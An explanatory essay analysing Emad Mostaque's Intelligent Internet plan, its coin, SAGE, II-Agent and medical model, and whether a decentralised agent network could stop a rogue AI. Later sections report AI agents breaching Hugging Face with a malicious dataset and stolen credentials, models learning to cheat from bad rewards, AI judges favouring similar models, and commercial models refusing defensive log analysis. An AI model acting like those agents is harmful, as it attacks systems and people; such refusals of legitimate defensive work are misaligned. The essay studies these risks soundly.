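In *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)* (2026), a May interview for the podcast /brainpower, Mostaque estimated that it costs about $20 to supply an AI with as many words as a person speaks in a year. That comes to $108 million a year for 5.4 million Irish people, so each coin would have to sell for about $220. An American champion with the same share of the coins would need nearly $14,000 a coin, because it would serve over sixty times as many people. The required price would also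 double each time the reward halved. But Mostaque expects the cost of AI to fall a hundredfold within a year, which would lower Ireland's required price to $2.20.

It is less clear why investors would buy the coins. Mostaque writes that a "verifiable slice of cognition" backs each one, but a buyer can't redeem the coin for anything, because the electricity behind it has already been used to answer someone's question, like that of the woman in Cork. Champions would need coins as a deposit, users would need them for fees, and local currencies would have to hold some in reserve. That demand could support the price once the network was busy. Until then, the coins would be worth whatever people thought others might later pay, and free AI for Ireland would depend on that price.

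### How would anyone verify a benefit?

Mostaque has published an outline of a method for this. A program scores the work, and the score has to reach a minimum for that type of work. Several champions check a random sample of the files behind the receipt. If any of these checkers disputes the receipt, the champion that did the work must hand over its files so that AI agents called Guardian Sentinels can run the check again. A champion caught cheating loses part of its deposit, and the network destroys the disputed coins.

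The whitepaper doesn't specify most of the numbers, including the minimum scores, how many champions check each sample, how large the deposit is and how much of it a cheat would lose. Own Your Mind credits Mostaque for marking such gaps openly instead of inventing figures.

A harder problem is that the method checks whether a computer did the work, and how well, but not whether anyone needed it. A champion could set up thousands of fake citizens whose agents ask about school grants all day. The answers would be real and might score well, but they would help nobody. Mostaque's defence is that accounts without proof of a real person get only the basic daily allowance of AI, which limits how much each fake account can use but not how many there can be.

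The reward also doesn't depend on the size of the benefit. A receipt that passes earns the same 50 coins whether it stands for one afternoon's questions or a month spent training a medical model. The whitepaper does not explain how a champion chooses which receipt to put in its block. If each champion chose its own receipt, each of the twelve would collect about a twelfth of the coins, regardless of how much good it did. Mostaque complained that YouTube pursued what it measured, and his currency could easily have the same problem.

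### From a currency to local companies

Foundation Coin came first in the 2025 plan, but by spring 2026 Mostaque was giving it less weight. He still told Shapira that champions would earn and sell coins. But he also said "who knows if we'll get there with the time that we have" about the "crypto angle", and that giving people the AI mattered more.

He explained part of the change to /brainpower. In his book he had proposed starting with small communities that others would copy. Over the following six months he changed his mind "completely", because he came to think that every country wants its own AI. He now planned state champions, such as an AI company for Utah or Bangladesh, and expected to announce them "in the next few months". They would earn money by buying AI from firms like OpenAI and passing it on to residents, and by helping local businesses use it. This is a more ordinary business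 than issuing a currency, and it could start without a blockchain.

Governments are interested. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. That is well short of every country, and many governments already have their own projects and may not want Mostaque's.

Mostaque has described the ownership of these companies in two ways. He told Shapira that every citizen would own the equity. A month later he said each company would start with a value of $1, local people would invest in the first round and multinationals in the second, and the company would then list its shares. In the same conversation he called the companies "100% locally owned", which seems inconsistent with letting multinationals invest. People with no savings would miss the first round unless somebody gave them shares.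 Mostaque has not said whether citizens could sell their shares. If they could, those who got them cheaply could sell as soon as the company listed. Alaska's oil fund avoids this by paying residents a dividend without giving them shares.

### SAGE

SAGE, the Sovereign AI Governance Engine, is the product Mostaque has promised most firmly. Saudi Arabia's FII Institute (2025), a non-profit that holds the annual Future Investment Initiative conference, launched it in Riyadh on 28 October 2025. Governments would use it to model the social and economic effects of a policy before adopting it. It would include assistants in many languages and an app store where local developers could offer tools for health, schools or transport. In its announcement, the institute credits "global AI experts" and does not mention Intelligent Internet, but according to the company's post that day, Mostaque presented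 SAGE with Peter Diamandis, who sits on the institute's board.

The version of SAGE that Mostaque described to Shapira would be easier to build. It reads each important new report on technology and works out what it means for a particular country, such as what an advance in robotics means for Rwanda. Today's AI agents are good at this kind of research and summarizing. Predicting how a new tax would affect employment is much harder, because economists with good data disagree about it and nobody can repeat the experiment. A government that expected the institute's version and received Mostaque's would have a useful briefing service, but it couldn't use it to test its laws.

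The choice of partner is also awkward for a product that promises independence. Own Your Mind points to the institute's links with the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and a foreign ministry might hesitate to type its draft policies into SAGE. The ministry could avoid the problem by running SAGE on its own computers, so Mostaque's promise to release all the code matters.

### The general-purpose agent

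The company's main working product is II-Agent, an open-source assistant that writes software, does research and makes slides. Intelligent Internet's *The Blog* reports that II-Agent's first full version scored 61.8% on Terminal Bench, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, compared with 58% for Anthropic's Claude Code. It also reports that this version scored 45.1% on SWE Bench Pro, which tests changes to real software projects.

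These are good results for such a small team, though Intelligent Internet built only the software around the underlying models. The web version offers Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, so its users still rely on the companies Mostaque wants to free them from. The whitepaper describes an agent that uses open models by default and calls commercial ones only if its owner provides access. Users can install II-Agent on their own computer and connect it to an open model, though it may then score lower than the published results.

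### Did its medical model beat GPT-5 and every doctor?

Mostaque told Shapira that in summer 2025 his company had trained a model with seven billion parameters that "outperformed GPT-5 and all human doctors". He appears to mean II-Medical-8B, which has eight billion. The company made it by training Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, further on medicine.

The most relevant published result is on HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, some with patients and some with medical staff. Doctors wrote a checklist for each conversation, with items such as telling someone who has chest pain to call an ambulance, and an AI model marks the replies against it. The updated II-Medical-8B scored 46.8%, according to company figures quoted in Own Your Mind. OpenAI's o3 had scored 60% when the test came out, and GPT-5 later did better than o3.

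Mostaque may have been thinking of the 46.2% score that OpenAI advertised when it launched GPT-5, which is slightly below II-Medical's. But that score was on HealthBench Hard, a selection of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, so the two aren't comparable. On this evidence, GPT-5 was clearly the better model.

His claim about doctors is better supported. In OpenAI's study, doctors who wrote replies without help from AI scored only about 13%. But they tended to write short answers, and long answers that mention everything score higher on a checklist. The test also leaves out examining a patient or noticing that someone looks ill, and an average for one group of doctors can't show that a model is better than all doctors.

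The company's own description is far more modest. It calls II-Medical the best open-source model below 32 billion parameters for medical conversations with several exchanges. The model is still useful because it runs on an ordinary computer with eight gigabytes of memory and needs no internet connection. Own Your Mind's reviewer installed it and found that it worked, but notes that it isn't meant for treating patients. Mostaque also said in the same interview that he didn't want any Reddit data in his medical AI, but he can't know whether II-Medical meets that standard because Alibaba has not published the data it used to train Qwen3.

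### Promises and delivery

By spring 2026 the company had delivered the parts of the plan that a small software team can build alone. The table compares the plan with what Own Your Mind found in April.

| Part of the plan | What the plan describes | What existed in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Coin | a currency run by twelve national champions | no coin, no test network and no named champion |
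| Personal AI | an agent for everyone, with a wallet | a free agent, but no wallet |
| Common Ground | rules for cooperation across a public network | open-source software, but no public network |
| Open datasets | data with fingerprints on a public ledger | 20 free datasets, but no ledger |

The datasets may be the most lasting contribution. One has 2.2 million examples for training medical models, and anyone can use it even if the company closes. Own Your Mind nevertheless advises against investing in the project, scoring its likely returns 23 out of 100. It also warns that someone unconnected with the company has created a token called "II".

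SAGE was already behind schedule. The FII Institute had promised an early version for the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and a full launch at its 2026 conference. In April 2026 Own Your Mind still listed SAGE as unreleased, and Mostaque told Shapira that a first version was about to arrive. He expected a few dozen institutions to have it around June and everyone to be able to download and use it in September. He said nations had lined up for it but didn't name any. It is unclear whether he met either date. If he did, the code should be available to download and at least one government should be willing to say it uses SAGE.

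The company's list of releases in May 2026 showed a new interest in physics but included no state champion and no coin. On 18 April, the anniversary of Einstein's death, the company published a tribute to him, followed by Logos, an AI system meant to reason from first principles, and then two papers. One argues that special relativity needs only one of Einstein's two starting assumptions, something Mostaque says everyone had missed for 121 years. But physicists have derived most of the theory from a single assumption since 1910, though they left open whether there is a finite maximum speed, which he says the algebra settles. Even if he is right, it is hard to see how this helps get SAGE to governments by September.

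### A warning about his own product

In May and June 2026 Mostaque also wrote four long papers on personhood, economics, law and the state, which he presents together in *Common Wealth* (Mostaque, 2026). The 2025 plan emphasized the prospect of a partnership between people and machines, while these papers focus on what people can keep as machines overtake them. He argues that an AI can never be a person, whatever it can do, because personhood depends on being born into the human family.

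Mostaque's papers on law and the state are directly relevant to SAGE. He expects machines to become better than people at every legal task we know how to measure, and thinks each improvement will move power away from people. He thinks the greatest danger is a "benevolent sovereign", a system that governs better than we could and that we can therefore never replace. He suggests asking whether any proposed change spreads power among independent hands or concentrates it.

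Intelligent Internet's plans do not clearly pass that test. Under the whitepaper's plan, a council of fifteen AI agents would eventually decide what counts as a public benefit, and people would sign off on the result. SAGE would use similar software to advise ministers in dozens of countries. Each country could change its own copy, which would spread power more than renting advice from a single American company. But after relying on SAGE for ten years, a ministry may have nobody left who can tell whether the advice is good, and the right to change the code would then be of little use.

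## Could Intelligent Internet hold back a dangerous AI?

Mostaque doesn't expect his plan to make AI safe. He told Shapira that even if everyone adopted it, he would find it hard to put P(doom) below 30 or 40%. That would lower his 50% estimate by only 10 to 20 percentage points.

Complete success is unlikely, so the expected benefit is smaller. If the world has a one in ten chance of adopting the plan, and adoption would lower the risk by 15 percentage points, the plan lowers the risk by 1.5 points on average. That is still a large benefit if you accept his numbers, because 1.5% of eight billion people is 120 million lives. The plan is therefore reasonable for one person to work on, but nobody should rely on it for protection.

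He described four ways it might help. Governments would get better advice, and each person would have an AI agent standing between them and everyone else's AI. Publicly owned companies would buy enough AI to influence the big labs. Finally, an attacker would have to overcome the computing power of the whole network.

### Governments, agents and customers

Mostaque hopes that governments will use SAGE, his policy software, to adopt measures such as making developers disclose their training data. But he also thinks it is too late for regulation to stop a rogue AI, in which case ministers could do little with the advice. The advice could also backfire, since a minister persuaded by it that superintelligence is near might decide to build it.

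The personal agent addresses a danger Mostaque takes seriously, an AI that achieves its goals by persuading people. Your agent could warn you that a caller is a fake or that an argument is incomplete. It could do much less about an AI that hacks a power station. An attacker who gained control of the agents could also speak to millions of people through the adviser they trust most.

Mostaque wants state champions, his citizen-owned AI companies, to become some of the biggest customers of OpenAI and Anthropic. He says this might change how those companies behave, but adds, "Who knows?" In July he put the two companies' combined revenue at about $100 billion, on The Beyond Tomorrow Podcast's *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren't Going To Stop it* (2026). The $108 million a year that an Irish champion would need is about 0.1% of that. At that rate, champions would have to serve 500 million people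 to provide a tenth of the revenue. Their money would also help pay for the research he would like to stop. If the cost of AI falls as fast as he expects, the champions' bills will shrink, and their influence probably will too.

### What does Bitcoin's majority rule protect?

Shapira asked how the plan would work against an AI that became "ridiculously powerful". Mostaque compared his network of agents to Bitcoin. An attacker needs roughly as much computing power as the rest of the Bitcoin network to disrupt it, and he thinks an attacker would probably have to overcome his network in the same way to do lasting damage.

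Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that introduced the currency, describes a way to prevent people from spending the same coin twice. A digital coin is easy to copy, so a customer could pay a shop and then send the same coin back to himself. Bitcoin's computers therefore collect payments into blocks, and adding a block requires solving a puzzle by trial and error. Each block builds on the one before, and everyone accepts the chain that took the most work as the true record. To take back a payment, the customer has to build a rival chain that leaves it out and overtakes the accepted one.

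Suppose the attacker has a share q of the computing power, so that he finds each new block with probability q. If he is z blocks behind and q is below half, his chance of ever catching up is (q/(1 − q))^z. With 30% of the power and ten blocks behind, his chance is (0.3/0.7)^10, or about 0.0002. With half the power or more, he is certain to catch up eventually.

A shop that waits for ten blocks before handing over the goods is less safe than this, because the attacker works in secret while the shop waits and is usually fewer than ten blocks behind. Nakamoto puts the attacker's chance of success at about 4%. To reduce that below 0.1%, the shop has to wait for 24 blocks, or about four hours. Against an attacker with 45% of the power, it has to wait for 340 blocks, or more than two days.

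Even an attacker who wins this race can only take back money he has recently spent. He can't create coins from nothing or spend other people's, because the other computers reject any block that breaks the rules.

The majority rule works because everyone who uses Bitcoin has agreed that the chain with the most work counts. No such agreement protects a power grid or a human body. A hacker may need very little computing power to find a way in. In July the OpenAI agents used a malicious dataset to make Hugging Face's servers run their code, then moved through its systems over a weekend with credentials they had collected, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). More processors than the attackers had wouldn't have fixed that vulnerability. Thieves have also stolen large numbers of bitcoins by getting the owners' keys, without outcomputing the network.

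The comparison doesn't even fit Intelligent Internet's planned ledger, where the champions vote in proportion to the money they have deposited. If twelve champions had equal deposits, an attacker could approve false records by stealing the keys of eight, or block all new records by stealing the keys of five, without needing much computing power.

### Could the network outcompute an attacker?

Mostaque may mean, more loosely, that a huge number of agents would constantly search for security flaws, repair them and watch for intruders. Computing power would help, but attackers have an advantage because they need only one way in. If a system has 100 flaws and the defenders have a 99% chance of finding each, there is a 63% chance that they miss at least one. The attacker still has to find it, and good engineers limit the damage that one flaw can do.

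The defenders would also start far behind in computing power. Mostaque told Shapira that the public sector has less than 1% of the world's AI computing power, so an attacker with 2% would have more than twice as much. Nakamoto faced a similar objection in 2008, when a member of a cryptography mailing list pointed out that criminals controlled networks of 100,000 or more hijacked computers. Nakamoto replied in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* that honest users need more power than any single attacker, not more than all attackers combined. This is reassuring if criminals compete with one another, but less so for AI agents, since hundreds of them worked together against Hugging Face.

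Mostaque's own belief that a superintelligence needs little computing power is a bigger problem for the analogy. "It isn't a million Einsteins in a data center," he told Shapira. "It's one person asking the right question." If he is right, one brilliant AI could defeat a million competent agents, however many chips they have.

Shapira made much the same objection when he asked why such an AI wouldn't "just know how to take over the world". Mostaque said the question was whether a "human colossus" of people and AIs would be more robust than a single AI that copies itself. He hoped that an AI trained openly on ethics might get there first. But he conceded that his plan might not stop a single dominant AI, and said there was not much anyone could do about that now.

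He could have replied that the defenders would learn the efficient methods too, and the number of chips would then matter again. But they would have to learn them before the first superintelligence acted. Open models lag the best closed ones by up to a year, which could be far too long.

### Would the agents fail together?

Mostaque wants the agents in his network to be "a bit different on their latent spaces", meaning they should have somewhat different internal representations of the world. This difference could matter more than the number of agents. If twelve national systems each had an independent 1% chance of falling to an attack, the chance of losing all twelve would be one in a trillion trillion. If they shared a model and the attack exploited a flaw in it, the chance of losing all twelve would be 1%.

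Most AI applications already depend on a few companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how to insure AI, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80% and warns that a flaw in one company's model could quickly spread to everything built on it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses mathematical models, with illustrative numbers, to show that adding more agents doesn't reduce this kind of risk.

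Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

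These shared mistakes make it risky to rely on one AI to check another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), on 98.4% of the questions at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. That is a bad sign for Foundation Coin, since Mostaque wants AI agents to settle disputes over other AIs' work.

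Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much a larger group helps. If each agent's errors have variance σ² and the average correlation between two agents is ρ, the variance of the group's average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where N is the number of agents. The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second doesn't. A group of any size is therefore worth at most 1/ρ independent agents. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. At that level, a million agents are worth about 1.3 independent ones. Among human forecasters the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3, so a large crowd of people is worth between three and ten.

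Ross and colleagues also put AI traders into a simulated market. With accurate information, the traders brought prices closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave them all false commentary valuing the asset at 25 to 30% less than it appeared to be worth, with instructions to trade on the lower figure. When every trader was an AI, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. A network of personal agents that all read the same convincing lie might make similar errors.

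None of these experiments tested whether different models are vulnerable to the same cyberattack, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether their results apply outside finance. The software around a model can also stop an attack that works on the model itself. Still, real diversity would probably require countries to train separate models from scratch, which few can afford. Retraining the same Qwen model on Irish or Kenyan data would leave most of it unchanged. Mostaque seems aware of the problem, since a published summary of The Beyond Tomorrow Podcast lists "monoculture" among the risks he raised.

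### Could the network itself go rogue?

Shapira compared the plan to a rocket powered by nuclear explosions, which flies well as long as nothing leaks. Even if the network were democratic and well aligned, he said, it would be "one command away from going rogue". He also compared Mostaque to Elon Musk, who responded to the danger of AI by building another AI.

Mostaque granted that his AI could go rogue. He thinks transparency makes this less likely, partly because people would know what had gone into the AI, whereas he says all other AIs serve corporate interests. He also said he was building "satisficing" AI, which does a particular job well enough and doesn't try to maximise anything.

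Some evidence supports his view of transparency. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material about biological threats from the data used to train open models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, although they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. Outsiders can check for this kind of safeguard only if developers disclose their data. But knowing the data isn't enough to predict what a model will do, because models can also learn to misbehave from badly designed rewards, as they did in the experiments on cheating. Intelligent Internet can't yet offer this transparency about data, because it builds on models whose makers haven't published theirs.

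Modest aims would make the network safer but weaker. An AI that drafts contracts well enough could not defeat a superintelligence, and an AI that could would itself be the powerful engine that worries Shapira. The plan makes more sense if the network catches dangerous AIs while they are still fairly weak. It might help against something like the agents of July 2026, which made mistakes and left plenty of traces.

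### Would it arm everyone?

Yampolskiy objects to the openness itself. On The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast, he said it made little sense to expect a 50% chance of eight billion deaths and then "give every psychopath access to the cutting-edge intelligence weapon". Publishing a printer driver's code makes the driver safer because many people can look for mistakes, but he doesn't think this works for an independent agent that nobody understands or controls.

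A rough calculation shows why he worries. If a billion people had a model that could help with mass murder and one in a million of them wanted to try, there would be 1,000 attackers. Defences that stopped 99.9% of them would still let one through on average.

"I would agree with that, actually," Mostaque replied, "but then on the flip side, it's coming anyway." He is right that Alibaba and others would release strong models without him, though one company's releases can affect what others do, as Sam Altman's 2022 email about Stability AI showed. The argument also weakens Mostaque's case for his own work, because if open AI is coming anyway, releasing more of it adds little danger but may not add much protection.

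Yampolskiy then asked whether Mostaque was building general superintelligences or narrow tools. "They're narrow tools," Mostaque said, describing competent civil servants, doctors and lawyers. Yampolskiy, who had just admitted that he knew nothing about the project, replied, "God bless you." But in April Mostaque had told Shapira that his company had decided to build "a general purpose agent". A program that only checks contracts can't plan a cyberattack, but II-Agent writes and runs software, so it isn't a narrow tool in the sense that reassured Yampolskiy. It probably adds little risk today because it relies on other companies' models.

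### Spreading defences

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more selective proposal in *d/acc* (2025). He argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help anyone attack. Better air filters in schools and offices, for example, would slow an airborne virus regardless of who made it, and nobody can use them to start a pandemic. A capable AI agent, however, can help both attackers and defenders.

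The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), though they are much less worried about superintelligence. They want societies to become more resilient, so that they can absorb attacks and recover. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, so they would rely more on email filters and other defences that an attack has to get through. They also think that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would create single points of failure.

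Mostaque gave an example of such a failure in July. He said Anthropic's Fable model had recently disappeared for 18 days at the request of the US government. People who depend on one company's model for their security could lose access to it when they need it.

These arguments support spreading protection widely, but they don't quite support Mostaque's slogan, "The only thing that can stop a bad AI is a good AI," because air filters and software updates could also stop some attacks by a bad AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is closer to Mostaque's view. Willison quotes Pachocki as saying that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure and guard against rogue agents, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

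Decentralisation also has limits. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) points out that small groups can use solar panels but only large groups can manufacture them. Similarly, a village can run an open model on its own computer, but somebody else had to make the chips and train the model. Besides decentralised defence, Buterin wants legal liability for AI and a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism in industrial hardware, according to Coinlive. Such a pause would do little good if Mostaque is right that a superintelligence needs few chips.

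### Open models in attack and defence

The best evidence that open-weight models can help in defence comes from the attack on Hugging Face. The company's staff first asked leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. It helped them do in hours what would usually take days, without sending any stolen passwords outside the company.

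Mostaque told Keating that Hugging Face had "defended" itself with GLM, which overstates the model's role. A separate AI-based monitoring system had raised the alarm, and staff used GLM to help work out what the intruders had done. Hugging Face recommends that other companies have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

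Attackers use open models as well. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malicious software that used an open Qwen model to write commands for collecting files from infected computers. But attackers also use closed models. That November Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic could at least ban the group's accounts, whereas a developer can't withdraw an open model from people who have already downloaded it.

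The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, considers open-weight models the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading lab, while it is testing a new model or after an employee misjudges one. The July 2026 incidents fit this prediction because they involved models that companies were testing. Those incidents provide less evidence about deliberate misuse, which may grow as open models improve.

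In the same month, Amodei set out Anthropic's position on open-weight models. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He doesn't want to ban open-weight models, but he wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. His company sells closed models and would benefit from tighter rules on its open competitors, which is a reason to check his claim about biology but not to dismiss it.

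Developers can also make open models safer before releasing them. Stephen Casper, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that some methods meaningfully reduce the risks, and that he expected 2026 to be a very big year for them. Intelligent Internet could use these methods on the models it trains itself, but it can't remove what Alibaba's models have already learned.

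The case for giving everyone capable AI is therefore stronger in computer security than in biology. A company can fix a security flaw within hours and send the update to millions of machines over the internet, but vaccines have to be physically delivered. None of the four parts of Intelligent Internet's plan would produce vaccines or clean the air. SAGE could advise governments to pay for both, which might do more against an engineered virus than any amount of computing power in the network.
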